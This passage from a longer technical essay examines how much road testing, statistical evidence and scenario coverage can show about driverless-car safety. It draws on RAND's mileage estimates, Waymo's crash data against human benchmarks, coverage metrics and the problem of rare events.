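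Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem, such as using a program's debugging history to predict its reliability. Programmers test the program until it fails, fix the fault and resume testing, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the ten-hour mission after 23 fixes. But faults would be so rare by then that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

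Speeding up the tests doesn't help much either. At ten inputs a second, 1.3 years would be enough to test a system that normally receives one input a day, but a flight control system already receives inputs at least that fast in normal use. Engineers also can't just install several separately written programs and multiply their small failure probabilities together, because experiments that Littlewood describes found that such programs don't fail independently. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one program is likely to be hard for the others.

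Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the debugging record of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean time had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken 70 times that long. The ratio grows because faults that show up often are found and fixed early, leaving the ones that hardly ever show up. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

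A fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. A company that took this advice would have to restart its mile count after every update.

Such reliability may still be possible. The argument is about what anyone can show before a system goes into service, and Littlewood accepts that the later safety records of some airliners bore out their engineers' claims. Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the argument but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation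 and the program that checked the results could be trusted.

### The mileage a driverless car would need

Matching human drivers is a far easier standard than the one for aircraft equipment. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, which at 25 miles an hour is about 270 deaths in a billion hours. Demonstrating that a car meets this standard is still hard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles of driving it would take. Its figures are answers to different questions, though they are often quoted as rival estimates of the same thing.

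| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long must a clean record be to show that the rate is no higher than this? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| How many miles does it take to measure a rate of about this size to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| How many miles does it take to show that a car 20% safer than this really is safer? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

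All the figures are for 95% confidence. The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile is about 275 million. This is the minimum mileage needed, because it applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody.

If a fleet has had *x* deaths, analysts have to estimate its death rate instead. Chance alone makes the number of deaths vary by roughly √*x*, so the relative error is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* at 95% confidence. Bringing the error down to 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people died.

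To show that a car is safer than human drivers, the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the car's. Kalra and Paddock use:

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that is in fact safer an 80% chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the required distance would be about 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. The mileage depends heavily on the gap between the two rates because the formula divides by the square of that gap. A car 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, while a car 50% safer would need roughly 1.1 billion.

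Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, 400 years for 8.8 billion and 500 years for 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. They thought even these figures were optimistic, because they had treated the rate for human drivers as fixed and known. Many injuries go unreported, and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in about two decades.

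### What earlier evidence can save

The required 275 million miles stay the same however thoroughly engineers have already checked the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues think this wastes information. Their 2019 paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results come in. This method normally needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has grounds for so much detail, and when a test produces few failures or none, the invented detail can decide the answer.

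In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend. Of all the complete sets of beliefs that fit these, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Bishop and colleagues developed the idea for systems such as reactor protection, and they warn that its results can be very pessimistic. Suppose that an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but has no idea how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 100, and it would be almost the same if the assessor were 99% sure of a much lower failure rate.

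For cars, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the engineers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and that before any road testing the assessor is 90% sure that they succeeded. In the worst case, the other 10% belongs to a car only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because that is the kind of bad car that is most likely to get through a test without a death. The odds at the start are 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. To be 95% sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death favours the good car slightly, and with λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the target, the mileage is:

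*n* = ln(19/9) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁) ≈ 0.747 ÷ 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But an assessor who started only 10% sure would have to multiply the odds by 171, which would take 476 million miles.

The reduction in test driving comes entirely from the starting belief. An assessor who was already 95% sure would not need to drive at all, so the basis for the 90% matters a great deal. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing it on simulation results and the past record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They also suggest giving the car a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop without machine learning, since engineers can check it by conventional methods. These suggestions are sensible, but the 2019 paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to justify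 beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

The conservative method also requires many more miles when there has been a death. Suppose one person has died and the company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. If it had initially treated every rate as equally likely, it would need 1.15 billion miles. With the conservative method and the same 90% belief as before, it would need 3.9 billion.

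Zhao and colleagues also tried growth models on the 528 occasions over 51 months when human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars in California. The better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. The researchers would use such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety, because even if the latest update had made the car far worse, the models would keep predicting improvement until the next failure.

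The mileages so far also depend on each mile being an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds a second number, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes them all, so passing 100,000 tests is no better evidence than passing one.

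Salako and Zhao considered a nuclear protection system with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands and an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that the tests were linked in this way. As the system passed more tests, the assessor's confidence in it rose, levelled off and then fell towards zero. Even a good system should fail eventually, so an extremely long clean record suggests that the tests may be too easy or that the checking program may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao give no mileages for cars, but a taxi's clean record is open to the same doubt if it drives the same quiet streets at the same hours every day.

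### Waymo's record against the forecast

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company was adding more than 4 million a week. At that pace, a fleet would take about seven months to drive the 125 million miles needed to measure an injury rate, and about 42 years to drive the 8.8 billion needed to measure a death rate.

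The forecast underestimated how fast a fleet could accumulate miles. Its main point still holds, because Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence after it had started to run cars without drivers. The company treats the record as a check after the fact and uses other methods to decide whether new software is ready.

The next table gives the overall results. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

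| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for differences this large. Even for serious crashes, the three events are compatible with a true average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles for injuries assumed a car only 20% safer than human drivers, and a much bigger difference takes far fewer miles to detect.

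Waymo's early driving record predicted its fleet's later average well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) analysed the first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, and found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. With almost 40 times as many miles, the figure is 82%. This isn't a clean experiment, because the cities, the software and some of the methods changed in between.

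### How fair is the human benchmark?

Waymo's taxis have driven so many miles that the main uncertainty in comparing them with human drivers is now the human crash rate, not Waymo's. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts with police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, used this general approach for 56.7 million Waymo miles.

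Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends heavily on location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, and these percentages differ mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

A comparison with human drivers also has to use the right units. When two cars collide, a police database has one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts how many of its own cars crash, so it has to compare that number with crashed vehicles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure would make a driverless fleet look about 1.7 times as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

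People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal road safety agency. The agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so it probably understates its reductions in those categories.

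Other differences are harder to remove. Driving late at night is more dangerous, but the public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the hours its taxis work. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it can't show whether Waymo's taxis crash less than a sober, attentive driver in a new car would on the same roads. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. The taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

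When Waymo's total passed 170 million miles, the transport journalist Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call its data incomplete. Waymo's own notes show several gaps. The company counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that says so, and lists the others as unknown. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police data would not count it as a crashed vehicle either. It also says little about freeways, where it has driven relatively few miles. The taxis are sometimes empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

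These gaps could change the percentages, but they probably could not hide a fleet that was worse than human drivers at avoiding injuries. Outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage. But Waymo supplies the mileage and the original crash reports, so such a check is weaker than an independent study with its own data.

### What remains too rare to measure

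Deaths are still too rare for a meaningful comparison. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to make one, and it does not report deaths as a separate category. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. That rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to city taxis.

The same problem appears when Waymo divides its crashes by type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected at the human rate. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human rate, and these 88 crashes make up nearly half of all the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

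Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because each version alone would have too few for a useful comparison. The 82% is therefore an average over many versions, but a passenger rides with only the newest.

### The average and the odd case

A crash rate is itself an average over situations. If situation *i* comes up *f*ᵢ times per million miles, and the car crashes in a fraction *q*ᵢ of those cases, then:

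crash rate = *f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + *f*₃*q*₃ + …

A driving record gives a good estimate of the total, but it gives a good estimate of a particular *q* only if the situation is common. Waymo's fleet would have met a situation that occurs once in 50 million miles about five times. If the cars injured someone every time, this would add 0.02 to a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is too little to notice in the average. If they avoided a crash all five times, the confidence bound would still allow a 45% chance of a crash on the next occasion.

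Success in similar situations is weaker evidence of reliability for software than for a mechanical part. If a beam holds ten tonnes in a test, an engineer can trust it to hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software lacks this continuity. It can handle two situations correctly and fail in one that seems to lie between them, because a particular combination of events triggers a fault.

In Kusano and colleagues' analysis, Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.14 million miles, ending in October 2023. Six weeks later, two of the taxis hit the pickup in Phoenix. The average was accurate, but nobody could have used it to predict what the cars would do behind a truck travelling backwards at an angle.

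## How much of the operating environment can tests cover?

Testers can stage a rare event, such as a pickup coming down the road backwards, on a track or in a simulator, as long as somebody thinks of it and there is time to run it along with the other tests. Engineers measure their progress by coverage, which is the share of some defined set, such as lines of code or types of scenario, that the tests have exercised. The choice of set matters because a company can truthfully report 100% coverage of one set when its tests have barely touched another.

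### Too many combinations to try

Suppose testers describe a traffic scene by twelve factors, such as the weather, the light, the road layout and a pedestrian's speed, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports that simulating a 30-second scene in CARLA took 20 to 25 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one computer would take about 155 years to run all the combinations. Ten thousand computers would finish in six days, which a large company could afford. But each further factor multiplies the work by five, and with twenty factors the same 10,000 computers would need about 6,000 years. These estimates assume only one run of each combination, and an occasional failure may take dozens of runs to appear.

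Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality, a term Richard Bellman coined. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that estimating a function of *d* variables to within an error ε can take on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations on a grid.

Five values per factor is also a very coarse grid. Speeds and distances vary continuously, and other road users make choices throughout the scene. If a driver can brake, hold speed or accelerate once a second, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds, and about 3.5 billion combinations for two such drivers.

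### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by covering every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all of them. The tool for it is a covering array, a table of tests in which all the possible values of any *t* factors appear together at least once. NIST, the American standards institute, gives an example with four factors that have two values each. There are 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair. Here is NIST's array with driving conditions filled in:

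| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | None | No |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Crossing | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Crossing | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Wet | None | Yes |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Crossing | No |

A car that fails whenever the road is wet and a pedestrian is crossing will fail tests 2 and 5, but one that fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on a wet night will pass all five tests, because none of them combines all four conditions.

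The reduction in tests is large because each test covers many pairs at once. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,650 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, one for each pair, so at least 25 tests are necessary.

For six factors, 25 tests are also enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, let *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 4, and for each of the 25 choices set the six factors to:

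*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b*, *a* + 4*b*

A sum of 5 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Because 5 is prime, the values of any two factors determine *a* and *b*, so each pair of values for those factors appears in exactly one test.

For twelve factors, a tester can run the same 25 tests and use each column for two factors, one from the first six and one from the other six. These tests miss only the combinations in which two factors sharing a column have different values. Another 20 tests cover those by setting the first six factors to one value and the other six to a different value, in each of the 20 possible ways. In total, 45 of the 244 million possible combinations cover every pair of values. Better arrays can reduce the number of tests slightly further. For seven factors with five values each, *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*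 (2019) gives the exact minimum as 29 tests.

Covering larger groups of factors takes more tests but is still feasible. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 4,295 tests that cover every combination of values for any four factors when there are twelve factors with six values each. Testing every combination of all twelve would take about 2.2 billion tests. Going from twelve factors to twenty raises the number of tests needed for four-factor coverage only to 6,015.

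### How many conditions does a failure need?

Whether testing every pair of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to make the software fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted those conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two conditions triggered 93%. They compared this with earlier counts for other software. In 109 medical device recalls, tests of every pair would have found 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. Some faults in early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server needed more conditions, but none needed more than six.

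The medical figure may be too favourable, because another 233 recalls lacked the detail needed for a count and complicated failures may be common among them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report studies in which pairwise testing could find anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults. NIST now calls the general pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that nobody can guarantee finding every defect.

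Driving software differs from most of these programs in ways that weaken the rule. The most similar program among them is NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Pairwise tests found more than 80% of some kinds of fault in its planning software, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

The rule works best if each factor has a few separate values. If a factor is continuous, testers must divide its range into classes and assume that the software handles every value in a class the same way. The F-22 failure apparently had a single trigger, a longitude of 180 degrees, which in principle made it the easiest kind to find. But a tester who divided the globe into five zones and flew once in each could have missed it. The Ariane 5 rocket disaster also had a single trigger. The rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's,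 and the software failed to convert the number.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for real-time software, where the order of events matters. Driving systems are real-time software. A neural network may also misread a camera image because of a pattern across thousands of input values that no list of factors describes, and even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 input values. Testers also have to think of the factors to list, and before December 2023 few would have included the direction a towed vehicle faces.

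### What coverage figures count

Coverage figures for driving systems refer to very different sets.

| What testers count | Coverage is 100% when | What the tests may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lines or branches of code | every line has run, or every decision has gone each way | situations for which nobody wrote any code |
| Neurons in a network | each neuron has been active in some test | most patterns of neurons active together |
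| Parameter ranges | each band of speed, angle and so on has appeared | most combinations of bands, and values outside the range |
| Scenario types | each type on a list has appeared | types not on the list, and most variants of each type |
| Parts of the operational design domain | each listed condition, such as rain or a roundabout, has appeared | most combinations, and conditions outside the domain |

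In the left-turn example, the car turns only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 40 metres away. Tests with gaps of 10 and 80 metres exercise both outcomes of that decision, so its branch coverage is 100%. Neither test is close to the 40-metre threshold, where a slightly late message changed the result.

Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which runs much the same lines of code for an empty road as for a road with a child in it. Neuron coverage, which is meant to be more informative, is the share of the network's neurons whose output has passed some threshold in at least one test. But a small set of varied images might activate nearly every neuron at least once while covering only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, since 1,000 neurons that can each be active or inactive have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

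### What "100%" of the approach angles leaves out

Chandra Shekar and Arab report full coverage of parameter ranges. They ran CARLA's built-in autopilot through 1,024 simulated scenes, half of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Five parameters described each encounter: the car's speed, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, the angle of approach, the starting distance and when the person appeared. The angle had eight bins, from 30 to 100 degrees in steps of 10. All eight appeared in the tests, so the paper gives the coverage as 100%. The other four parameters also scored 100%, so the overall index, the average of all five, was 1.0.

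The index counts each parameter's bins separately and ignores combinations. The bins allow 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 512 scenes with a pedestrian or cyclist can have covered at most 3.4% of them. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for a perfect score, because no parameter had more than nine bins. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical. This figure is more informative than the index, although it depends on their having identified the right combinations.

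The angle range leaves out people who approach at less than 30 degrees or more than 100, such as a cyclist riding almost parallel to the car. This gap matters because the danger was greatest at the lower end of the tested range. Crossings at 30 to 45 degrees often led to near-collisions, while those at 80 to 100 degrees were safer. The five parameters also omit rain and darkness, although the sensors sometimes detected people late in those conditions.

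The car had a collision in 89 of the 512 scenes with a pedestrian or cyclist, so full coverage does not mean that the car did well.

In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) also claim 100% coverage of a parameter space, using 1,880 simulations. The parameters were the car's speed, the time left before a collision and the grip of the road, all at a T-junction. That space may be reasonable for studying one emergency manoeuvre, but the 100% figure applies only within it.

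### Lists of scenario types

Testers need a list of scenario types before they can count them, and small changes to the list can change the result a lot. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes an experiment using drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. The researchers treated each vehicle in turn as the test car and searched for ten types of scenario, such as another car cutting in. At least one type was present about 75% of the time. Adding an eleventh type, in which there is no vehicle ahead, would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing the whole list with "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also give 100%, although those two types would be useless to a tester.

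The researchers also checked whether the recordings contained enough variety within each type. They used 18 tags, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle in the left lane, which makes 180 pairs of a tag and a type. If *N* is the number of scenarios found for a pair and *n* is the number a tester wants, then:

coverage = average over all 180 pairs of min(*n*, *N*) ÷ *n*

When each pair needed at least 10 examples (*n* = 10), coverage was 100%. The rarest pair had only 12 examples, so coverage would fall below 100% at *n* = 13. Testers cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

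De Gelder and colleagues accept an earlier argument that a useful coverage measure should be able to reach 100% in practice. A measure based on miles or individual scenes cannot reach 100% because there is no limit to either, and one based on a finite list can do so only by leaving things out. De Gelder and colleagues also point out that the conditions a car must cope with may differ from its operational design domain, the conditions its developer designed it for. Full coverage of that domain would not reveal the difference.

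Another approach is to compare the test set with real traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) turns each traffic scene into a graph, with a point for each road user and links that show who is following, beside or facing whom. Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 patterns by hand and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns accounted for 62% of the points, so many road users fitted none of them.

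The comparison revealed gaps that a simple checklist would miss. A vehicle pulled out of the lane ahead at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, and a checklist would have counted this pattern as covered because it appeared in both. Vehicles in the simulator also seldom drove at some speeds that were common on real roads.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together, which lets testers look for gaps without writing a list. But similarity depends on what the graph records. Their network received each road user's type and speed, whether it was at an intersection or had just changed lanes, and its links to others. With only that information, a pickup moving backwards behind a tow truck could look like an ordinary vehicle following another.

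Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, suggests that testers report where coverage is thin alongside their results. A language model proposes "risk slices", which are conditions such as night, glare or a pedestrian half hidden by a vehicle, and engineers review them. Each slice gets a weight based on how serious a failure would be, how likely the condition is, how difficult it is expected to be for the software and how much good average results might lead people to overtrust the system. Testers then spend their limited time on the images with the highest total weight.

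Hüger tested this method on a small pedestrian detector, using 1,000 images from a driving dataset. Among 200 images chosen at random, 34.0% both belonged to a risk slice and contained a pedestrian that the detector missed. Among the 200 with the highest weights, the share was 98.5%. The method is good at finding failures, but failures were common here because the detector missed most pedestrians in every set. The detector also helped to assign the images to slices, and a pedestrian it missed could not add to an image's weight.

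Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes and three showed glare. The selection included both night images but none with glare. A good average over such a set would provide almost no evidence about driving at night, and Hüger's rule is to publish the result with that limitation stated.

### When one test does not stand for its neighbours

A bin or a type is useful only if testing one situation in it provides evidence about the others. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that testing an autopilot in one situation often doesn't provide such evidence. They say testers usually assume that autopilots are rational and determinate. A rational autopilot that passes a difficult test will also pass easier versions of it. A determinate autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from some starting point would also complete it from every point along the way.

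For example, an autopilot that stops in time for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead but hits one 30 metres ahead, at the same speed, is not rational. A tester who sees it stop at 20 metres still needs to test it at 30. Li and colleagues examined eight open autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. Commercial systems may do better, but a company that relies on bins would need to check that its own system has them.

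Li and colleagues also question how much some tests add to coverage. If a car drives through a green light at constant speed, it passes whether or not its software detected the light. If another car swerves in front of it too late for braking to help, it fails however well its software works. Both tests would still fill a coverage bin. The researchers conclude that, for present designs, testing cannot give strong guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties, and they want developers to build in rationality and determinacy from the start.

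### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can use their records to estimate how much is missing from a list of scenario types. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem. In the classic version, a football fan buys stickers at random and wants to know how many it will take to get every player. Here each stretch of recorded driving is a sticker and each scenario type is a player. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of samples needed to see them all is:

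E = ∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*))(1 − e^(−*p*₂*x*))…] d*x*, for *x* from 0 to infinity

A tester does not know how many types there are, so Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical unseen type with probability *p* and scale down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1. They then run repeated simulations to find how many samples are needed for, say, a 99% chance of seeing every type. If the real record has more samples than that and contains no new type, they consider the list complete down to probability *p*.

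The method's examples use mostly invented mixes of traffic. One mix has 45 types on a motorway and another has 30 types in a city, each from 50,000 samples.

| Traffic mix | Probability of the unseen type | Samples needed for 99% | Is a record of 50,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.0001 | 46,561 | Yes |
| City | 0.0001 | 63,862 | No |
| Motorway | 0.00001 | 512,982 | No |
| City | 0.00001 | 458,658 | No |

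The city needs more samples for the larger probability, 0.0001, because half of its known types are rare too, and the collector has to find them all. In the other cases, the rarest type determines the number of samples, and the formula for repeated simulator runs gives almost the same result. For a probability of 0.0001, it gives ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001), or about 46,000. For 0.00001, it gives about 460,500, which matches the city figure. The motorway figure is probably about 11% too high, which a simulation that used 0.000009 by mistake would explain.

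A scenario type with a probability of 0.0001 is not very rare on the road. Suppose a car enters a new scenario every 30 seconds and averages 25 miles an hour. It would meet this type about once every 2,100 miles, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet it nearly 2,000 times in that week.

The model also assumes that samples are independent, but scenes from one drive share the same weather and often the same traffic jam. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios specific to mountains. The calculation also covers only one unseen type at a time, so it puts no upper limit on how common all the unseen types could be together.

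The Good–Turing estimate addresses that total. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of encounters so far and *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, then:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *N*

To see why, we can treat any one of the *N* encounters as the latest. It would have been new at that point only if its type appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of *N*₁ encounters. For example, if a test fleet records 10,000 encounters and 40 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. Luck alone could easily move this estimate by a tenth of a percentage point either way.

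The two methods are more useful together. By the rule of three, any particular type still missing after 10,000 encounters probably accounts for less than 0.03% of encounters. If the missing types together account for 0.4%, there are probably more than a dozen of them. Neither calculation can identify them or show whether the car would handle them safely.

### Many rare situations together

A common way to develop driving software is to drive until something goes wrong, fix the fault and drive on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that this may not be enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many different events, each very rare, make up much of the total.

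Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once in 10,000 miles, but one car's surprises come from ten types and the other's from 100,000. Suppose also that the engineers fix each type perfectly the first time they see it. If type *i* occurs *p*ᵢ times per mile, the expected rate of surprises after *n* miles is the sum of *p*ᵢe^(−*p*ᵢ*n*) over all types.

| | Ten types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once in | 100,000 miles | 1 billion miles |
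| Surprises at the start | one in 10,000 miles | one in 10,000 miles |
| After 1 million miles | one in 220 million miles | one in 10,000 miles |
| After 1 billion miles | practically none | one in 27,000 miles |

The second car's engineers fix about 100 types of surprise in the first million miles, which hardly changes how often surprises occur. Each type occurs once in a billion miles, too rarely to matter much on its own, but together they make up nearly all of the remaining risk.

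A larger fleet also encounters these surprises more often. *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, infers this from Koopman's argument. In its example, a few test cars that drive 10,000 miles a week would have one surprise a week, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have 400.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail of real driving is. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that random variation in both human and automated driving follows a form of power law. Under a power law, probability falls much more slowly as events become more extreme than it does under a bell curve. This gives Koopman some support, but the finding concerns how vehicles move, not how many kinds of strange object or event there are.

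The example is also too pessimistic in one respect, because a good fix can cover many types at once. Software that learns to follow the actual motion of a towed vehicle may also cope with towed boats and caravans. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases will help. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero". A person at a distance helps a car out of a situation it can't handle, which works only if the car, or somebody watching it, recognises the trouble in time.

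Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the difficulty arises because dangerous events are rare and a huge number of variables describe the scenes in which they occur. The shape of the distribution, they argue, is not essential. Koopman asks whether the list of surprises ever ends, but the problem Liu and Feng describe would remain even if it did. If there were only ten types of dangerous event and each occurred once in a billion miles, engineers would still have trouble collecting enough examples to learn from.

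Their mathematical argument is about training. A neural network learns by small adjustments, and the computer estimates the direction of each adjustment by averaging over a sample of data. Suppose that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the average except noise, and that only a share ρ of the data comes from dangerous moments. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that:

variance using all the data ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × variance using only the dangerous moments

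If one scene in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large, so noise hides the useful signal. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Keeping only the crash data would not solve this, since the network also needs near misses to learn what works. Liu and Feng suggest several remedies, including generating rare scenarios artificially.

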